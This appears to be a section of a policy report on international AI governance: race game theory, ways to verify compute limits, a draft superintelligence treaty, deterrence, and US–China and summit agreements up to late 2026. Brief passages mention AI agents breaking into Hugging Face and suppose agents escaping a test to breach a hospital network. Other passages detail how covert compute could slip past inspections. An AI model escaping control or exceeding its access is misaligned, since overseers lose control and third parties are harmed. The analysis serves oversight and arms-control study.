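**High danger (c = 3): each country does better by holding back if the other does**

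| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Country 1 races | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

When the danger is low, both countries race and get 5, although both would get 6 if they held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back is worth little because each side gains by breaking it. When the danger is high, a country that breaks a mutual promise gets 5 instead of 6, so neither wants to. But if one country expects the other to race, it will race too, because it gets 3 by racing and only 1 by holding back.

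Racing against a rival that holds back raises a country's expected share of the prize by (0.5 − x) × (A − B), which is 2 in this example. If c is below 2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If a government raises its estimate of the danger, c, from 1 to 3, the second table applies. If it then decides that coming first is worth 16 instead of 10, the gain from racing rises to 3.5, and the first table applies again because 3.5 is more than 3.

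Even in the second table, holding back is the better choice only if the chance that the rival will also hold back is above 2/c, which is 67% when c is 3 and 20% when c is 10. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma of this kind. If superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, as supporters of racing assume, a race also makes war and loss of control more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question that assumption in *Against racing to AGI*. If a rival could catch up within months, the gap between A and B would be small.

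*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar game to work out when countries would pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. A country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a country that wins after pausing causes none. The table applies the paper's formulas to two equally capable countries and shows how bad a catastrophe must be, as a multiple of the value of winning safely, for a country to pause.

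**How costly a catastrophe must be before equal rivals pause**

| Situation | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, outcome fairly predictable | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, outcome less predictable | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser still gets 30% of the prize, outcome fairly predictable | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Uncertainty about who would win therefore favours restraint, because skipping safety work gives a smaller advantage. Sharing the benefits also helps. A large lead has mixed effects. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both countries make the same choice, it pauses whatever its rival does once a catastrophe is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. The country behind joins the pause only when that ratio is above 3.6, because pausing gives up nearly all its chance of winning. This is an argument against building a big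 American lead before negotiating, unless the United States also offers China a share of the gains.

Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see the danger as high enough to justify a pause. Their evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls and government actions from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's executive order, which has since been revoked. One can infer little from it about what the American and Chinese leaders believe now.

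### What rivals should know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that rivals can race harder when they know more about each other. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is s, it causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures the enmity between them.

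**Chance of disaster when μ is 1.5, from the model's formulas**

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Less enmity between teams makes a disaster less likely, while adding teams usually raises the risk. The danger also falls as μ rises, because skill then matters more than skipping safety work. Knowing about rivals' progress is harmful because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut safety to stay ahead.

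This does not mean that countries should avoid inspecting each other, because the teams in the 2013 model cannot make an agreement or respond to what they see a rival do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can each stop for good, and suggests that the results may also apply to countries. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends by a definite point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and stop too. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. But when trust is limited, faster detection can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

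In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can slow down and speed up again. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide their internal progress, because a cheating firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Together, the three papers suggest that inspectors should report whether a country is keeping to the agreed limits but reveal as little as possible about how capable its models are.

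### How the expected date changes the game

Abraham and colleagues also model the two countries playing over many rounds. In each round AGI may arrive, and if it doesn't, both countries earn something from ordinary AI progress. In the low-danger version of this game, mutual restraint lasts only if it earns more before AGI arrives than racing alone would. With a constant yearly chance of AGI and a median arrival two years away, restraint has to earn at least 0.41 more per year. With a median of 20 years, 0.035 more is enough. The nearer date makes restraint harder to sustain, requiring an advantage almost twelve times as large, because the prize is closer.

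If both countries believe the danger is high, a near date can instead favour restraint. Suppose c is 3 and racing earns an extra 0.1 a year from better products. Mutual restraint is then stable if the median date is two years away. It is not stable if the median is 20 years away, because the danger seems too remote to outweigh those earnings. Short timelines make both the prize and the danger matter more, so their effect depends on which the government thinks is larger.

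Countries can also threaten to race if the other side does. That threat is weaker when AGI is near, since a cheater may win before its rival can retaliate. Governments would also have less time to build trust and inspection systems, even if both sides want them.

### How inspectors could check an agreement

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a country used its declared computing power as it claims, and that it has no large undeclared supply.

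Each country would start by declaring its data centres and the chips in them. Other countries could compare the list with sales records, electricity use and satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI has located sites holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though it focused on large sites and has traced 15.7 million chips to their owners. They think around a million chips would be impossible to trace.

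Satellites can reliably identify a data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because its cooling towers are unusual for a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips needs only the same kind of cooling as a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Running at 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in less than ten months, which is more computation than most Claude models of 2026 took to train.

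Tracking chips is more promising than searching for buildings. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could register every new chip at the factory and follow it to a declared site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also describes chips that prove their location by how quickly they respond to servers in known places, though an owner who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the response.

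Some customers rent chips instead of owning them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that auditors could estimate each customer's computation by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed used and how long they ran. It also notes that cloud companies would have to share information, because a customer could split a large job among several of them.

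At declared sites, inspectors could count the chips, install cameras and make surprise visits. None of this needs new technology, and Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often make up for missing technical tools. The obstacle is that governments and companies would have to let foreign inspectors in.

Finding out what the chips computed is much harder. A data centre could log its jobs, and inspectors could rerun a sample to see whether the results match, then check that the chip time left unaccounted for was too short for a forbidden training run. Power meters alone are a poor substitute. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate from measurements of Nvidia's A100 chips that, in the worst case, a power record cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of a machine's declared capacity. Rerunning declared work, under the strictest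 conditions they consider, cuts this to 5.9%, which is still the work of 5,900 chips in a data centre with 100,000.

Other methods record or restrict the data that moves between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a 2026 design for a device that records a cluster's traffic for later checking. Inspectors could also group chips in blocks of, say, 128 and allow only slow connections between blocks. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions, but they could not efficiently train a large model together.

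The checks must show one side that the other is following the rules while also protecting both sides' most important secrets, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Inspectors could rerun jobs on a small cluster that both sides have examined and guard together, and take away only the result, such as whether a run stayed below the limit. Some chips already have a sealed area that can run only code both sides have approved, but a government with physical access to the chip may be able to break into it.

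Inspectors can also interview staff and protect whistleblowers, and intelligence agencies can look for hidden projects. Baker and colleagues consider these methods the closest to being ready to use, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose its staff for loyalty.

**What verification could use now and what it still needs (rough estimates, except for the two published hardware estimates)**

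| Step | Available now | Still needed | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring data centres | Company, power and sales records; satellite images | A way to find small hidden sites | Months for declarations; unknown for small sites |
| Tracking chips | Factory and shipping records | Location checks that owners cannot fake | 1–2 years for a register, longer for secure location checks |
| Inspecting sites | Visits, chip counts, cameras | Trained inspectors and permission to enter | Months to 2 years |
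| Checking computations | Job logs and interviews | Shared clusters, monitoring devices, meters inside chips | Published estimates: under 2 years to design and test one add-on device; 5.5–8 years until chip meters are widespread |
| Protecting secrets | Supervised access; sealed areas in some chips | Protection against a hostile government | Several years |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use. On the same constant-chance assumption, the chance that the meters will be widespread before AGI arrives is only 6–15% if the median date for AGI is two years away, and 45–58% if it is seven years away. Ansari finds that the tools a treaty most needs are also the least developed. An agreement in the next few years would therefore have to rely mainly on physical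 inspections.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, published a full draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept at a monitored site. Running at 40% of top speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, while 10,000 would take about three days.

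The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the limits harder to verify. Countries that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions, and members could disrupt a dangerous project if these failed. Scher and colleagues want the whole world included because they estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, someone else would catch up in perhaps two years.

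The main objection to the treaty is that it demands enormous sacrifices to prevent a danger that neither government takes seriously enough. It would cap training compute below the amount used for DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, and the halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist. They reply that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify these sacrifices, and that countries could start with transparency measures and tighten the rules in stages. This is a reasonable answer for a government that accepts that the risk is that high, but one that doesn't is unlikely to agree to the later stages.

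Scher and colleagues expect to verify the research ban partly by interviewing and watching the few thousand or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills. This check will also weaken if AI systems do more of the research, as they already do at Anthropic, because a secret project will need fewer people and inspectors will have fewer potential informants.

### Deterrence without a treaty

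Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect countries to deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening sabotage. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival's superintelligence would endanger a country's survival whether or not the rival controlled it, so the country would disable the project before it was finished. Each government would hold back because it expected the same response to its own project. Sabotage could range from cyberattacks to the destruction of data centres.

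Deterrence needs no signed agreement or foreign inspectors, and it could work between governments that don't trust each other. The main objection is that it could start a war. Nobody has defined how much AI progress should provoke an attack, and such progress is harder to recognise than a missile launch. A government might strike a harmless project by mistake, or wait too long because it didn't notice that one laboratory had developed better methods. A country that expected sabotage might also hide its data centres or spread them out.

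Supporters can reply that the danger of escalation exists anyway, because a government that feared for its survival would consider sabotage with or without a doctrine. Announcing in advance which projects are unacceptable would make mistakes less likely. That is a good reason for governments to discuss such limits, but they would then need much the same information as they would under a treaty. Threats are also of little use against a secret project.

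### Agreements on specific dangers

A narrower agreement would deal only with dangers that countries share and leave them free to compete. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to test how much a frontier model would help someone get weapons of mass destruction. If the tests showed an unmanageable risk, the developer would have to reduce it before releasing the model widely.

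Such a rule is easier to accept because it barely affects who gets AGI first. If a rival's cheating lowers a compliant country's chance of coming first only from 50% to 45%, the gain from cheating in the RAND game falls from 2 to 0.4, which makes mutual restraint stable even at the low danger level of 1. The US and Chinese governments also both want to keep terrorists from getting a pathogen.

The objection to a narrow agreement is that it does not address the race. Companies could still use a dangerous model internally or lose control of one while obeying every rule about weapons tests. The usual reply is that small agreements build trust and give inspectors practice, but they do so only if they include real checks. Baker and colleagues note that much of the technical work of checking is the same whatever the rule. For example, inspectors still have to confirm that the model they tested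 is the one the developer released. Governments could begin with tests of models that are already on sale, because there are fewer secrets to protect.

### How far nuclear inspection is a guide

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines its methods one by one as possible models for AI. The agency keeps accounts of nuclear material, as inspectors could for chips. It also seals equipment and installs cameras. The seals don't make cheating impossible, but they reveal tampering. Ansari argues that this is the right standard for AI hardware too, since no chip can resist every attack by a government.

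The agency's history also shows the danger of inspecting only what a country declares. In the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while the government ran a secret weapons programme. The agency discovered the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War, and in 1997 it introduced an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. An AI agreement would need to give inspectors such access from the start.

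However, AI chips have many more ordinary uses than plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Inspectors can treat a missing batch of plutonium as an emergency, but the same chips can forecast the weather or train a forbidden model, so inspectors would have to check how chips are used as well as where they are. A spy can also copy a finished model, which is a file, while each bomb needs its own material. And the IAEA mostly inspects countries that have no nuclear weapons, whereas American and Chinese inspectors would examine each other's most valuable projects. That is closer to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites.

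The greatest difference is that the amount of computing power needed to build a dangerous model keeps shrinking. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and physics sets a minimum that no design can get around. For AI, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 100 in a little over four years. Inspectors would then be looking for something that fits in a shipping container instead of a building with cooling towers. A single discovery can also speed up the decline. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold.

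Registering every new chip would still help, because it works regardless of the size of the site. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as dangerous AI requires less computing power, searches for hidden chips will fail first and chip tracking will keep working for longer. The longer countries wait to start a register, the more untracked chips there will be. Eventually, ordinary gaming computers might be enough to build dangerous AI, and no government could reasonably monitor all of them.

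The checks in an agreement based on computing power will therefore weaken within a few years unless the agreement also restricts research into better algorithms, as the draft treaty would. Restricting research is far more intrusive than anything the IAEA does. A government that cannot accept such restrictions could still gain time with a temporary agreement whose limits both sides review every year.

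## What countries have agreed so far

No international agreement yet includes the inspections that a limit on AI development would need. Existing cooperation ranges from shared scientific reviews, which commit governments to almost nothing, to duties that a regulator can enforce. Countries have made the most progress on the least demanding forms of cooperation.

### Shared scientific assessment

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the first global AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and 30 governments, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development nominated experts to contribute, as Negele and colleagues note. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report reviews what AI can do, its dangers and the available safeguards, but recommends no policies.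 The United States declined to back the second edition, as Bengio confirmed to *Time* magazine, even though a report without policy recommendations should be easy for governments to support.

The report is most useful to governments that have no testers of their own. Its main weakness is that it falls behind events. Bengio's team published two short updates in late 2025 because a yearly review was too slow, but the second edition still came out too early to cover Claude Mythos Preview, which followed two months later, or the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents three months after that.

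In August 2025 the UN General Assembly also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to every country. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel summarizes the evidence on non-military AI each year, but it cannot inspect companies or set limits.

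UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in November that the panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from, while the dialogue gives each of them a voice, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). That broad membership is the panel's advantage over Bengio's report, but it takes time to organise. The UN agreed to the panel in principle in September 2024, and its members were approved almost 17 months later.

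### Joint testing

Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. China is not a member, and Germany has no seat of its own. Negele and colleagues cite Germany's absence from important AI safety forums as a sign that Europe is poorly prepared.

The network has run several joint tests. In the first, testers from the United States, Britain and Singapore examined Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. In the second, members tested two models in ten languages. A third, in July 2025, covered AI agents, including whether they leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud and cyberattacks.

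These exercises produced methods rather than decisions about models. The first two used models that anyone could download, so developers did not have to reveal secrets and the results could not delay a release. The American and British institutes went further in late 2024, when they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. But the companies took part voluntarily and could release the models whatever the testers found.

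In December 2025 the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The new name describes a narrower purpose, improving the science of testing, and no longer implies that members share a view of the danger. The change may have been necessary to keep the United States involved. It would be a reasonable concession if the joint tests continue, since a later treaty would depend more on comparable test results than on what the network is called.

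### Incident alerts and the US–China talks

An alert system would let one government warn another that an AI model had escaped or been stolen. The most important such system now planned is between the United States and China. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) reports that officials from the two countries discussed AI during trade consultations just before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls this the countries' first AI dialogue, although their officials had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden.

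After the visit, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to "Super Intelligence (SI)", President Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the channel is not limited to systems that surpass people. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" according to the American text and "in November 2026" according to the Chinese one.

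Neither announcement defined an incident, named the offices that would handle calls or gave an opening date. The two governments can be specific about what they have settled. The Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), also includes a reciprocal tariff reduction worth $30 billion. The 1963 agreement on a hotline between Washington and Moscow specified the equipment and the cable route, and the line was working ten weeks later.

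Suppose American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's network. This would look to China like an attack from American computers. American officials could quickly call to explain that it was an accident and say which connections to cut. But the caller might have to reveal what the model could do, and Chinese officials might suspect a cover story. The two sides therefore need to agree beforehand on what a caller must disclose and who may disclose it.

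A hotline is also useless if nobody answers it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. Regular drills would help create that habit.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, as Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Trump also said some "joint guardrails"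 were needed but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

**What the two governments wrote and what officials said (September to November 2026)**

| Subject | Where it appears | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Regular AI dialogue | Both governments' written statements, September | Agenda and participants |
| Incident channel | Both governments' written statements, September | What counts as an incident, who answers, when it opens |
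| Memorandum on military crisis communication | China's written list, September | Its date, and whether it covers AI |
| Keeping AI under human control | China's account of the November talks | What control requires |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks, November | What the guardrails are |
| Humans in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's remarks, November | Which decisions, and how anyone would check |

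The military understanding may be sincere, but neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). An officer who approves a computer's list of targets after a few seconds counts as "involved" in the decision. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed a narrower principle, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put it in writing.

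### Political declarations

Political declarations are public promises with no legal force. The four global AI summits each produced at least one.

**The global AI summits**

| Summit | Main results | Who joined |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI; start of the shared scientific report | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
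| Seoul, May 2024 | Company safety commitments; plan for the network of institutes | 16 companies, later 20; 27 countries and the EU, without China, signed a statement on severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on open, inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 signatories, including China but not the United States or Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on access and benefits; company pledges on usage data and multilingual testing | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China |

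After Seoul, the summits focused less on catastrophic risks. Many countries supported the New Delhi declaration, partly because it required little of them. At the New Delhi summit, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

In Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. Each company would state what level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework, according to METR. The poor grades mentioned earlier suggest that publishing a framework does not ensure a company follows it.

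The promise to stop has proved fragile. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that stopping would achieve little while rivals continued. However, California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice have made part of the Seoul promise enforceable.

Governments have done worse with their own Seoul promise. The 27 countries and the EU intended to develop shared thresholds for severe risks and have proposals ready for the Paris summit. They produced none, and they still had no shared thresholds when President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered leaders and companies for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026.

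Six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call that day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Others could still sign. The list published a day later in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain but leaves out one of the companies, Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though Bessent joined the discussions, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

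The most concrete promise in the Paris Call is that developers will build ways to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. This goes further than the many testing rules that apply only at release. Signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. If they do, a small country could compare models without testing them itself.

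Other commitments are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but the declaration does not specify who decides when that is. They will comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which adds nothing where no such standards exist. On alerts, the signatories recognise the value of better reporting and exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration sets no deadlines, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth.

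The published versions also differ on verification. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text list it among the areas where results are urgent, but the Canadian text does not. The difference has little practical effect, because no version describes how signatories could check one another.

At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on November 23, Guterres urged countries to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Guterres also wants countries to share information about near misses,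 which can reveal faults before they harm anyone.

The deadline is ambitious, given that the UN took 17 months to set up an advisory panel. In 2023 Guterres asked countries to conclude a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons by 2026, but in November 2026 he was still asking them to begin negotiations. His term ends on December 31, 2026, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading.

A UN framework would also have to offer something to countries without frontier developers. The Barbados summit's declaration calls for more investment in AI capacity in the Global South, and participants proposed regional pools of AI chips. Shared access to chips could give them a reason to accept common rules, but these countries cannot make the United States or China do the same.

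### Binding duties

No treaty limits how capable a model the United States or China may build, or requires either country to allow outside testing. The EU's AI Act is the main example of countries agreeing to shared, enforceable rules for frontier models, and it works because the EU already had a legislature, regulators and courts.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty that countries outside Europe can join, opened for signature in September 2024. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It exempts national security and mostly exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use. A company could therefore develop a dangerous model for internal use with few restrictions under the convention.

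### Whether small steps lead to a stronger agreement

Supporters of modest cooperation expect it to build the trust and methods that a later agreement will need. The history of nuclear testing gives some support to this view. In 1976 governments set up a group of scientists to work out how to detect underground explosions with earthquake sensors. The group ran international trials while the United States and the Soviet Union were still rivals, and its work became the basis of the monitoring system for the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests. The treaty is still not in force, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it, but its sensors have detected every nuclear test that North Korea has announced.

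The joint AI tests could play a similar role. If two laboratories get different results from the same model, a treaty limit based on that test would lead to disputes, so it makes sense to agree on the method first. But the scientists needed 20 years, and if the median date for AGI is seven years away and the chance of it arriving is the same each year, there is only a 14% chance that AGI is more than 20 years away. The network of institutes also leaves out China, so its work builds trust mainly among countries that already cooperate.

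Sceptics reply that these meetings look like progress while competition determines policy. Negele and colleagues describe how the United States treats leadership in AI as essential to its security and restricts sales of advanced chips to China. The Shenzhen understanding came as Washington was tightening a ban on Chinese companies, according to Udinmwen. Roytburg notes that Trump publicly rejected guardrails while his officials discussed them with China. At home he preferred September's voluntary accord with AI companies. Declarations can do harm if they persuade voters that governments have dealt with the problem.

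Export controls alone do not settle the argument, because rivals can compete and negotiate at the same time. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties while building new missiles. A better test is whether a government gives up anything because of the talks.

**What would support each view by the end of 2027**

| Area | Cooperation is leading to more | Cooperation is mostly for show |
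|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | Both sides hold drills or use it in a real incident | It never opens, or goes silent during a trade dispute |
| Joint testing | China takes part, or several institutes test unreleased models together | Tests cover only public models |
| Use of results | A regulator delays a release because of a foreign or joint test | Results change no decision |
| UN framework | The United States and China accept shared limits and outside checks | The deadline passes, or the text has no limits |
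| Export controls | One side offers relief in return for inspections | Controls change without regard to the talks |

So far the sceptics are closer to the truth about the United States and China. None of their AI agreements has required either country to delay a model, limit a data centre or admit an inspector. Allies have done better. Their institutes have tested unreleased models together, and European regulators can now enforce promises similar to those companies made in Seoul. The US-China incident channel is still worth building, because it costs very little and neither country has to slow down to use it.
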